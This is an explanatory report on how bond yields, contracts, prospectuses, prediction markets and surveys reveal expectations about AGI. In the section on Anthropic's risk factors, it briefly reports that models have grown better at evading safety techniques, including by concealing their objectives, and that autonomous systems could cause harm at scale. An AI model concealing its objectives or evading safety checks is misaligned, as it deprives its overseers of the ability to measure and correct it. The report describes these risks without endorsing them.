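The formula has some support in the data. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high yields on inflation-linked bonds have tended to precede a decade or more of faster growth. Chow and colleagues also found that real rates rise with growth forecasts in a survey covering 89 countries. Earlier studies found a weak or even negative relationship, but many of them estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which is unreliable when inflation is changing quickly. None of this evidence includes growth near 30 percent.

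In the January 2023 online post that first set out the argument, Chow and colleagues calculated that a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points to 30-year real rates, and a 50 percent chance by 2032 would have added 6.5. The actual 30-year rate was 1.6 percent, and real rates in their data had never exceeded 5 percent. They concluded that investors were giving very little weight to transformative AI within ten years.

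### Real rates have risen, but is AI the reason?

The best measure of real interest rates in the United States is the yield on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. In early December, ten-year TIPS yielded 2.95 percent above inflation (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). In July, the Treasury had sold ten-year TIPS at a yield of 2.438 percent, which *美国10年期TIPS中标收益率创2008年以来新高* (东方财富网, 2026) reported as the highest auction yield since 2008.

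The same yield has risen by about four points since March 2022, when it was below minus 1 percent. More than half of the rise came before the end of 2022, when the yield had reached 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues attributed that part mainly to high inflation, the war in Ukraine and the central bank's response. About 1.35 points came later, during the AI boom, which is less than the four points the formula predicts for a technology that adds four points to growth.

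Halperin attributes "some" of the rise in interest rates since 2021 to AI investment, Roytburg reports, but gives no figure. The large technology companies are spending around 2 percent of GDP a year on data centers and equipment. When they borrow for this, they compete with other borrowers for savings, which pushes rates up whether or not the investment pays off. The part of the rise that comes from this spending is therefore no better evidence about AGI than the spending itself.

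Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, looked more directly for AI's influence on the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up its movements in the three days around each important piece of news. Around releases of major AI models, it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise since 2020 and central bank meetings for none, so Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle.

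Three-day windows would miss an influence that builds gradually, such as construction spending. The estimates also stop at the end of 2025, so they leave out this year's rise in yields, which *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) finds was mostly in real yields and not in expected inflation. But if investors had been learning from new models that explosive growth was coming, the estimates should have risen around the releases.

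Policymakers also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, who expects AI to raise the natural rate by increasing investment and reducing saving. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, expects AI to hold down costs and inflation, which would allow lower rates.

### Why do bond yields fall when new models come out?

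*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) is the most thorough study of how bonds react to AI news. The latest version covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Andrews and Farboodi measured the change in US government bond yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it, and repeated the analysis with 15 days.

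On average, yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and they stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because outside testers already had access to some of the models. Yields on TIPS fell too, so the movement wasn't just a change in expected inflation. Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 mostly moved as they would have around randomly chosen dates.

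A tenth of a point is small enough to be a coincidence. The Treasury's ten-year real yield rose almost three times as much in ten days this November, from 2.63 to 2.92 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi therefore compared the actual release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates. After correcting for testing many bonds, they found that a result as extreme as theirs would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time with the 15-day window and about 13 percent with the 30-day window. The evidence for an effect is fairly good over the shorter window and weak over the longer one.

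Halperin infers that the market "on average has been disappointed" by new models. In the simplest version of the theory, each release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that would add up to about 1.5 points of growth or 3 points of risk. It is hard to believe that investors lost that much faith in AI during three years of rapid improvement, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the estimates surprisingly large.

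Their other results are also evidence against the idea that yields fell because investors were disappointed. They sorted the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. For 17 releases, the typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier, and for the other 13 it moved later. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases that forecasters took as good news for AI progress. If investors were simply disappointed, yields should have fallen around the other 13.

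One possible reason good news about AI would lower interest rates is that the gains are unequal. Blockworks describes two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca that reach opposite conclusions. In the first, people expect AI to take over most work and rush to buy a share of its future earnings, which raises interest rates. In the second, AI lowers rates even though growth accelerates. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this could happen if the owners of shares get richer while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to lose out. A related theory is that wealthy people save more of what they gain, and some of those savings go into bonds.

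Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer a different explanation. They argue that AI makes the government a safer borrower, because faster growth brings in much more tax but raises spending only slightly. Investors would then accept a lower yield. They calculate from official budget figures that an extra tenth of a point of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this explanation, because the price of insurance against a US government default showed no clear pattern around the releases.

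Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, questions whether AI releases in general lower yields. Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 47 models. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around closed-model releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Since the two kinds of model use similar technology, investors may be reacting to who will profit from AI, or the release dates may coincide with other news.

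These studies weaken the argument from interest rates, which depends on yields rising when people expect AI to increase growth. If good news about AI can lower yields, then a low yield doesn't prove that investors are skeptical. The bond manager PIMCO argues that AI may hold down real rates for some years even if it raises growth later. But yields in these studies moved by only about a tenth of a percentage point, whereas the formula predicts a rise of eight percentage points if growth goes to 10 percent. Unequal gains could plausibly outweigh the effect of a small rise in expected growth, but they probably couldn't offset an enormous one, since people who expected to become extremely rich would control much of the wealth and would want to spend some of it early.

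### How much growth do people expect from AI?

Halperin helped run a survey that put the question directly to people ranging from members of the public to AI researchers. According to Roytburg, who gives no separate figures for each group, most expected AI to add about half a percentage point to annual GDP growth. After ten years, that would make the economy about 5 percent larger than it would otherwise be, which is a big effect for one technology but far smaller than that of the Industrial Revolution.

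Official and private forecasters expect even less. KfW (2026), a German state-owned bank, lists estimates for the United States of 0.1 percentage points a year from the Congressional Budget Office and 0.3 from both the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas and Goldman Sachs. European economists were more optimistic in a 2023 survey that Chow and colleagues cite. In that survey, 64 percent chose the answer that AI would raise world growth to 4 to 6 percent a year over the next decade, though many added that they expected a smaller increase.

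By Halperin's rule of thumb, an extra half a percentage point of growth would raise real interest rates by about half a point. That effect would be nearly impossible to detect within a four-point rise that has several other causes. Current yields are therefore consistent with what most survey respondents expect, but they would look much the same if AI added nothing to growth.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, used spending on AI to estimate expected growth and got a more dramatic answer. Andrews and Farboodi summarize the result as high growth expectations with a great deal of uncertainty. Companies also invest to keep up with their rivals, which weakens this and any other argument from spending. But the result does show that bonds and data center investment can suggest different expectations about the future.

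### Could investors be wrong?

Chow and colleagues rely on the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what is publicly known. In one of their examples, shares in lithium producers rose 461 percent after the United States announced its first hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, while shares in producers of radioactive metals stayed flat. From these price movements, the economist Armen Alchian correctly concluded that the bomb used lithium, a fact that was still secret.

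The bomb example is less reassuring than it sounds, because some people already knew what was in the bomb, whereas nobody knows when AI will transform the economy. Investors also have no earlier case of 30 percent growth to learn from. In early 2023, a skeptic could reasonably say that bond traders had never thought about AGI. By late 2026, AI spending had changed the finances of the world's largest companies, so traders had probably considered AGI, though they may still be wrong about it.

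A better objection is that few people can make money from a correct forecast about the distant future. Someone who expects real rates to jump can borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and hope to buy them back for less. The potential profit is large, since Chow and colleagues calculate that a three-point rise would cut the value of one fund of long-term TIPS by about 60 percent. But if the jump is eight years away, the trader has to cover the interest on the borrowed bonds until then, and a fund manager's clients may leave after two bad years. The trader would also make no profit if AI killed everyone before rates rose.

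Chow and colleagues reply that people who expect AI to bring either riches or extinction could borrow now and spend the money, without needing other investors to change their minds. This works only for people who can borrow at close to the government's interest rate, and most can't. A small group with good reasons to expect AGI soon might therefore have little effect on yields. Halperin seems to accept something like this, since Roytburg describes the market as combining the views of the general public, not those of AI enthusiasts on X.

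Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to treating "economic growth" as one thing. This could matter, as Chow and colleagues discuss, if AI leads to new goods that people want so badly that an extra dollar remains valuable even to someone much richer. For example, someone who expected a treatment in 2035 that added 20 healthy years of life would have a good reason to save for it. Real rates might then stay low despite rapid growth, although they would still rise if investors feared extinction.

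### What prices can rule out

How strongly current yields count against an economic explosion depends on how likely and how soon it is supposed to be. Suppose growth will average either 2 or 10 percent a year over the next ten years. With *ρ* at 1 percent and *σ* at 1, as before, the theory gives these ten-year real rates:

| Chance that growth averages 10 percent | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
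| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 100% | 11.0% |

A 50 percent chance adds less than half of the full eight points because people still save in case the boom doesn't happen.

The actual yield of 2.95 percent matches the top row, but that is partly luck, since the same formula gave too high a rate in 2022. The change since then is a better guide. If AI caused the whole rise of 1.35 points since the end of 2022, and investors gave the boom no chance then, they would now give it a chance of about 23 percent. If AI caused only a quarter of the rise, the figure would be about 6 percent. So investors as a group almost certainly don't think 10 percent growth over the coming decade is likely, unless good news about AI lowers yields far more than anyone has found. A chance of one in ten would fit the data well.

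Ten-year yields are less informative about a boom that starts late. Even a 50 percent chance that growth stays at 2 percent for seven years and then jumps to 10 percent would add only about 1.1 percentage points to the ten-year yield. Yields on 30-year bonds would be a better test of that forecast, though they are more sensitive to worries about government debt.

Share prices and interest rates can't rule out human-level AI that spreads slowly. The definitions of AGI by Morris and colleagues and by Hendrycks and colleagues are based only on ability, so a system could meet either one but have little effect on GDP if companies were slow to adopt it or laws restricted its use. Sequoia's definition requires even less. A real yield of 2.95 percent is consistent with the belief that AGI arrived in 2026 and will add half a percentage point to growth.

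## What happens when a contract or a prospectus has to define AGI?

For nearly seven years, Microsoft and OpenAI had an agreement that depended on the arrival of AGI. They changed how they would decide whether it had arrived more than once, and in April 2026 they replaced that condition with fixed dates and a limit on payments. Anthropic and SpaceX had to describe their AI in prospectuses, where misleading statements can lead to lawsuits. The largest hopes and fears they express there are about "advanced AI" and "frontier models".

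### From "pre-AGI" technology to $100 billion

In July 2019, OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing power. It thought building a product would change its focus, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Under the resulting clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through the companies' announcements.

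OpenAI alone could decide when AGI had been achieved, and the only public definition was the one in its Charter. OpenAI would have benefited from declaring AGI early, because it could have taken its technology back just as it became most valuable, while a later declaration would have let Microsoft go on selling it. But OpenAI had a reason not to rush, because it still needed somebody to pay for its computing.

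Willison also recalls a 2023 joke by the finance columnist Matt Levine, in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, sends its investors a check for their limited return and says "bye", and soon nobody needs Microsoft products. The clause could only really matter if AGI changed less than that and software licenses still had value afterward.

According to a December 2024 report in The Information that Willison quotes, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That total was about $100 billion, according to OpenAI's documents for investors.

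Defining AGI by profit makes sense as a way to protect investors. Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay its early backers in full, so OpenAI couldn't get out of the agreement just by announcing an impressive model. The definition also made the contract's AGI milestone a distant one, which suited Microsoft. If OpenAI's sales stayed at their April 2026 level of about $2 billion a month and it kept a quarter of that as profit, it would need nearly 17 years to earn $100 billion.

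Accountants can check a company's profits, whereas nobody has a standard way to check whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work. But profit doesn't measure intelligence, since an oil company can also earn $100 billion. Under a profit-based definition, only one of two equally capable AI systems might count as AGI because the other had more competitors. A system could also become AGI without changing, once its sales had grown enough, and a lab that built a human-level AI and gave it away would never meet the definition.

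The wording also weakens the test's main advantage, because it refers to the ability to generate profits rather than to profits already earned. The two companies could have ended up arguing over a business plan instead of audited accounts.

### An independent panel

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI it made. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* stressed that OpenAI could no longer declare AGI unilaterally. The panel came out of a negotiation in which Microsoft had more leverage. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its business, and could have lost as much as $10 billion if it hadn't finished restructuring by the end of the year.

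Under the new deal, AGI would have smaller consequences than before. If the panel verified it, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights. Microsoft would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access was due to end in 2030 anyway. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. The deal also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI itself, alone or with other partners.

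An early verdict still favored OpenAI and a late one still favored Microsoft, but less strongly than before, because Microsoft now owned about 27 percent of OpenAI. If a verdict saved OpenAI $1 billion in payments to Microsoft, Microsoft's net loss would be roughly $730 million, because it owned 27 percent of the company that kept the money.

A panel stops one side from deciding in its own favor, and its members could examine unreleased models and private test results. But the experts would still need a definition. They could have verified AGI immediately under the definition from Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, but under the one from Hendrycks and colleagues they would have had to refuse as long as models couldn't store new long-term memories. The choice of panelists could therefore have decided the outcome, and OpenAI's announcement didn't include their names, the criteria or the method of appointment.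 Judges and arbitrators can use earlier cases to interpret vague words such as "reasonable", but there are no earlier cases on AGI.

The panel also couldn't act until OpenAI declared AGI, so it could block a premature claim but could do nothing if OpenAI had AGI and kept quiet, for example to avoid new regulation.

On February 27, 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same. The statement didn't include the definition, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the $100 billion test was still part of it. Amazon announced a large investment in OpenAI the same day. GeekWire, a technology news site, reports that Microsoft's share of revenue extended to what OpenAI earned through other cloud companies. The more OpenAI sold through Amazon, the more it would save if a panel verified AGI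 early.

### Dates instead of AGI

Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the clause in their new terms of April 27, 2026. OpenAI still pays Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but now up to a total cap. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud service. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* puts that share at 20 percent.

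The dispute behind the change was about cloud services rather than intelligence. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft worried that this would violate their contract. According to The Decoder, Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, worked out the new terms personally.

The change doesn't clearly show how near the two companies thought AGI was. If OpenAI had expected a panel to verify AGI within a year, it would have been giving up the chance to stop its payments more than three years early, which suggests that it didn't expect this. Microsoft's concession points the other way, because the exclusive rights it gave up would have lasted only until AGI, and losing them would have mattered little if it thought AGI was close. Both companies may simply have preferred terms they could plan around.

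| Terms | Who could declare AGI | What would follow | Who gained from an early declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI | Microsoft loses its commercial rights | OpenAI |
| 2023, reported in December 2024 | OpenAI, once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits | The same | OpenAI, though the test made an early declaration very hard |
| October 2025, reaffirmed in February 2026 | OpenAI, if a panel agreed | Revenue sharing and exclusive rights end; rights to models last through 2032 | OpenAI, less so because Microsoft owned about 27 percent |
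| April 2026 | Anyone | Nothing | Neither company |

Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced the "AGI era" in September, a little over four months after the clause ended. If he had said the same thing in March, Microsoft's lawyers might have asked whether it counted as a declaration of AGI. By September, no money depended on his statement under this contract, so it is weak evidence of AGI, but nobody can accuse him of making it to avoid paying Microsoft.

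### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $15 billion in OpenAI by the end of March and another $35 billion later. Two days before the announcement, a Reuters article by Sharma, *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*, cited a report from The Information that the $35 billion depended on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or going public. The companies were still negotiating, and Reuters couldn't immediately verify The Information's report.

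In its announcement, Amazon promised the $35 billion "when certain conditions are met" and mentioned AGI only in the standard line about OpenAI's mission. GeekWire found in Amazon's regulatory filings that the company can buy the remaining shares whenever it wants, but must buy them if OpenAI goes public or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurs. The second trigger would give Amazon five business days to pay, but the public version of the filing omits its definition. The obligation expires at the end of 2028. The filings therefore confirm the reported condition about going public but leave open whether AGI is also a condition.

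Altman seemed to deny that the Amazon deal has an AGI condition. "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," he told CNBC, and GeekWire took this as a sign that the deal has no AGI clause. Taken literally, though, he ruled out only deals that AGI would end, as in the arrangement with Microsoft, whereas in the reported version of the Amazon deal AGI would trigger a payment. His statement would be true whether the undisclosed milestone is AGI, a revenue target or a certain amount of computing power.

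If the milestone is AGI, OpenAI would again gain from declaring it early, and this time it would have a deadline. The cost to Amazon would depend on the share price. Amazon's exact commitment is $34,999,999,447.98, because the price of a share doesn't divide evenly into $35 billion, which suggests that the companies have already fixed the price. If so, Amazon would gain if the shares were worth more than that when it had to buy them, and lose if they were worth less. It would lose most if OpenAI met the definition of AGI without impressing investors, which is more likely if the definition is loose.

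A public offering is a much better condition for a contract than AGI, because everyone can see whether and when a company has filed the documents.

### What Anthropic and SpaceX tell shareholders

The risk factors in a prospectus, the section on what could go wrong, are legal statements to people deciding whether to buy shares. The State of AI contrasts them with Anthropic's earlier talk of existential risk, which did the company little harm and helped set it apart from rivals. But legal liability doesn't make every sentence in a prospectus equally credible. Wang (2026), reporting for Reuters, notes that risk factors also shield companies from future lawsuits. Investors may sue over a danger the company left out, but they have little reason to sue over a warning that never came true. A company therefore risks fairly little by listing many things that "could" happen. A plain statement in the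 prospectus of what its AI already does is stronger evidence than the same words on a podcast.

On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic states its public purpose as responsibly building and maintaining "advanced AI" for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI's mission is similar but refers to AGI. The wording matters legally because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must balance this purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. "Advanced AI" plainly includes the models Anthropic sells today, so the purpose applies without anyone having to decide whether AGI has arrived.

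Anthropic's risk factors are exceptionally long, at 69,800 words compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). They fill 93 of 335 pages, while SpaceX's fill 38 of more than 250 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several of the filing's warnings. Anthropic says that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that autonomous systems could do harm at scale without human involvement. Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so the company says its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline. It also says the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic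 accident. Ortutay reports another warning, that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

None of these warnings depends on a definition of AGI, because a system could conceal its objectives or attack a power grid even if it failed half the tests of whether it matches a well-educated adult.

Most of the warnings are also about what might happen, which limits their value as evidence. In the most informative one, Anthropic says its models already write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform its research, including research on safety. This is good evidence that agents do valuable work inside a leading lab. It is much weaker evidence of AGI, because it doesn't show how often the agents fail or how closely people supervise them, and code and research are only two kinds of work.

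Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger. On his reading, the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats aligning its models as a mostly routine problem, and tries to sound as much like a normal company as it can. By comparison, Nolan notes that Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Mowshowitz also says the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. This description is more useful to an investor than a claim that AGI is near, because Anthropic could report each year how much of its research the models do.

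Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else. He traces the prospectus back to the railway manias and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. Prospectuses do leave this gap, since they cover harm to other people mainly where it would also cost shareholders money.

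The long glossary in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines AI and "frontier model" but not AGI, though it has entries for "lunar mass driver" and for "Kardashev Type II", a civilization that uses all the energy of its star. A separate entry for AGI is hardly needed, because the definition of AI already includes machines that comprehend reality, exhibit creativity and make critical decisions with growing autonomy, which is more than several published definitions of AGI require.

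SpaceX's expectations appear in its market estimates instead. It values the AI market open to it at $26.5 trillion, including $22.7 trillion for business applications. The business part is nearly three times the roughly $8 trillion that US knowledge workers are estimated to earn, so it is hard to see how customers could spend that much unless AI did a large part of the world's office work or created enormous new industries. SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $6.4 billion. The company is also developing Macrohard, a platform meant to create "a fully AI-operated software company". Such a company would pass the AGI test that Lex Fridman put to Jensen Huang if it were worth $1 billion, but SpaceX presents Macrohard as one product among many.

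The risk of legal liability didn't keep SpaceX from making ambitious claims. The company presents these figures as estimates and beliefs, which are difficult to prove false, and warns that its market forecasts may be inaccurate. Its risk factors are more sober, and Wang found them far more cautious than Elon Musk's public statements. They warn that data centers in space rely on unproven technology and may never be commercially viable. Some of the warnings about AI are almost mundane. Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now* describes a warning that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of the company's chatbot, Grok, could get SpaceX into trouble with regulators.

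### Betting on an announcement

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, face the same difficulty as contracts because traders have to know in advance what will count. Polymarket, one of the largest, has a question on whether OpenAI will announce AGI by December 31, 2026. "Yes" wins if OpenAI or an official representative announces by then that the company has created an AGI, according to the rule as reproduced by Struct, a site that tracks trades. The rule doesn't define AGI, so traders are betting on what OpenAI will say rather than on what its models can do.

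In June 2026, "Yes" traded at about 12 or 13 cents on the dollar, which implies a 12 or 13 percent chance. In late 2025, The Information had reported a chance of 11 to 15 percent on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi, so the end of the Microsoft clause in April made little visible difference. But the price isn't strong evidence, because only 504 people had traded, for a total of about $78,000, and many trades were for less than $15.

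Brockman's remarks on September 3 are a hard case for this rule. He is OpenAI's president, so he surely counts as an official representative, and he said of AGI, "I think we're there." The rule also allows traders to rely on a consensus of credible reporting, and some headlines attributed the claim to OpenAI. But he called it a personal belief, and when a reporter asked, he didn't confirm that it was a formal declaration. "No" seems the better reading, because an executive's opinion about AGI isn't a company's announcement that it has built it, but a reasonable person could disagree.

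The process for settling the bet wouldn't necessarily help. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* points out that the rule refers to several sources but gives no way to break a tie between them. Polymarket uses an "optimistic oracle", in which someone proposes an answer and it stands unless somebody else disputes it. If the dispute continues, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on it. They would be voting on what Brockman meant rather than on Astra's abilities.

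A stricter rule can remove most of this ambiguity. In the market listed in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a company must state explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, and phrases such as "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" don't count. "Welcome to the AGI era" would presumably fail. But a start-up with a mediocre chatbot could satisfy the rule with one sentence in a press release. In June, traders put the chance that some company would make such an announcement at 64 percent before 2029 and 73 percent before 2031. Traders in another market, listed in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, gave OpenAI alone a 44 percent chance before 2030.

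According to The Information, traders on Manifold, a site that uses play money, saw about a 50% chance that AGI itself would arrive before 2036. The comparison is rough because the Manifold figure is older and comes from different people, but together the prices suggest that some company will probably announce AGI years before most traders expect it to exist.

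## How far do AGI forecasts depend on the definition, and would other terms serve better?

Changing the definition of AGI can move a forecast by decades. In one large survey of AI researchers, two definitions that sound nearly the same produced dates 69 years apart. But forecasters who share a definition also disagree, so better wording would resolve only part of the disagreement. More specific terms work better than "AGI" for most forecasts, though none covers everything people use "AGI" for.

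### Two dates from one survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, meaning that machines without human help could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Separate questions covered the full automation of labor, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. That forecast did not reach 50 percent until 2116.

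A job consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. The date for full automation should therefore be no later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines, but respondents were told to consider only what was feasible, not what anyone would adopt. A likelier explanation is that people picture a list of separate skills when they read "every task" and surgeons and detectives when they read "every occupation". The gap also appeared in an earlier survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), whose 352 respondents put the full automation of labor 122 years away, much later than high-level machine intelligence.

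Sarma and colleagues report that the wording of the question can also shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years, even under a single definition. For example, people tend to give earlier dates when asked for the year in which the chance of AGI reaches 50 percent than when asked how likely AGI is by a particular year.

The dates were also unstable. They were 2060 and 2164 in the 2022 survey, and a single year of news, including the launch of ChatGPT, brought them forward by 13 and 48 years. The 2023 survey is now mainly of historical interest because it came before nearly all the agents that people cite as evidence for AGI.

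### Current forecasts and what they are about

A newer and more exact survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from April and May. It counts an AI system as AGI if it is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor, and outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, expected it in 2047.

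The experts' overall probability of AGI reaches 50 percent in about 2057, allowing for a 20 percent chance that it doesn't arrive this century. Assuming that it does arrive this century moves the date to 2050. The institute's post also contains two definitions of AGI. A footnote describes it as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

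Metaculus splits the term in two. Its weaker question, which a user called Anthony posted in 2020 as *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, requires one system to pass four tests:

- a fairly easy version of the Turing test
- a test of ambiguous sentences, with a score of at least 90 percent
- the SAT mathematics exam, at the level of the 75th percentile of students
- the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which it must explore every room

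The stricter question requires an AI system to pass a two-hour Turing test with questioners who are trying to expose it as a machine, score highly on exams in many subjects, program well, and control a robot that assembles a model car.

In the second half of 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were September 2027 for the weaker question and November 2030 for the stricter one, and neither question had resolved. A year earlier, the stricter forecast had been June 2033. The weaker forecast hardly changed overall, although it slipped from October 2027 to June 2028 before coming back. This is odd given how much AI improved that year. One possible reason is that somebody has to run the question's exact tests on a single system and announce the result, and AI companies have little to gain from one of those tests, which involves exploring a 1984 video game.

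The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts two events that it defines without using the term AGI. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast in November that the superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. It gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

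The leaders of AI labs also expect advanced AI soon, but they describe different systems. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that there was about a 50 percent chance of a system with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. Amodei's "country of geniuses" is many AI systems that each match the best human experts. OpenAI's cofounder Ilya Sutskever said that an AI that can learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, according to The Information.

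An AGI forecast is hardest to use when it doesn't define the term. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of nine predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". Benaich is unusually careful about grading old predictions. Of the previous year's ten, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and he requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. "AGI 2027" states no conditions, so next year's grade will depend on a definition chosen afterward.

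| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 | 2023 |
| The same survey | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 | 2023 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | A system on sale beats 90th-percentile professionals in all non-physical occupations | 2050, if it happens this century | April and May 2026 |
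| Metaculus, weaker question | One system passes four tests, including a video game | September 2027 | Second half of 2026 |
| Metaculus, stricter question | One system passes harder tests, including robot assembly | November 2030 | Second half of 2026 |
| Hassabis | A system has all of people's cognitive abilities | About 50% by 2030 | January 2026 |
| Amodei | A "country of geniuses" in a data center | 2026 or 2027, give or take a year or two | February 2026 |
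| AI Futures Project | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Benaich | "AGI", undefined | 2027 | October 2026 |

### A disagreement about a word or about the world?

One way to find out whether a dispute is only about a word is to ask both sides a question that has a measurable answer and doesn't use the word, and see whether their answers match.

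By that test, much of the argument between Jensen Huang and Gary Marcus is about what "AGI" means. Both could accept that the best agent matches professionals on 41.3 percent of freelance projects and still disagree over whether to call it AGI. If they also disagreed about when agents will reach 90 percent, that disagreement would be about facts.

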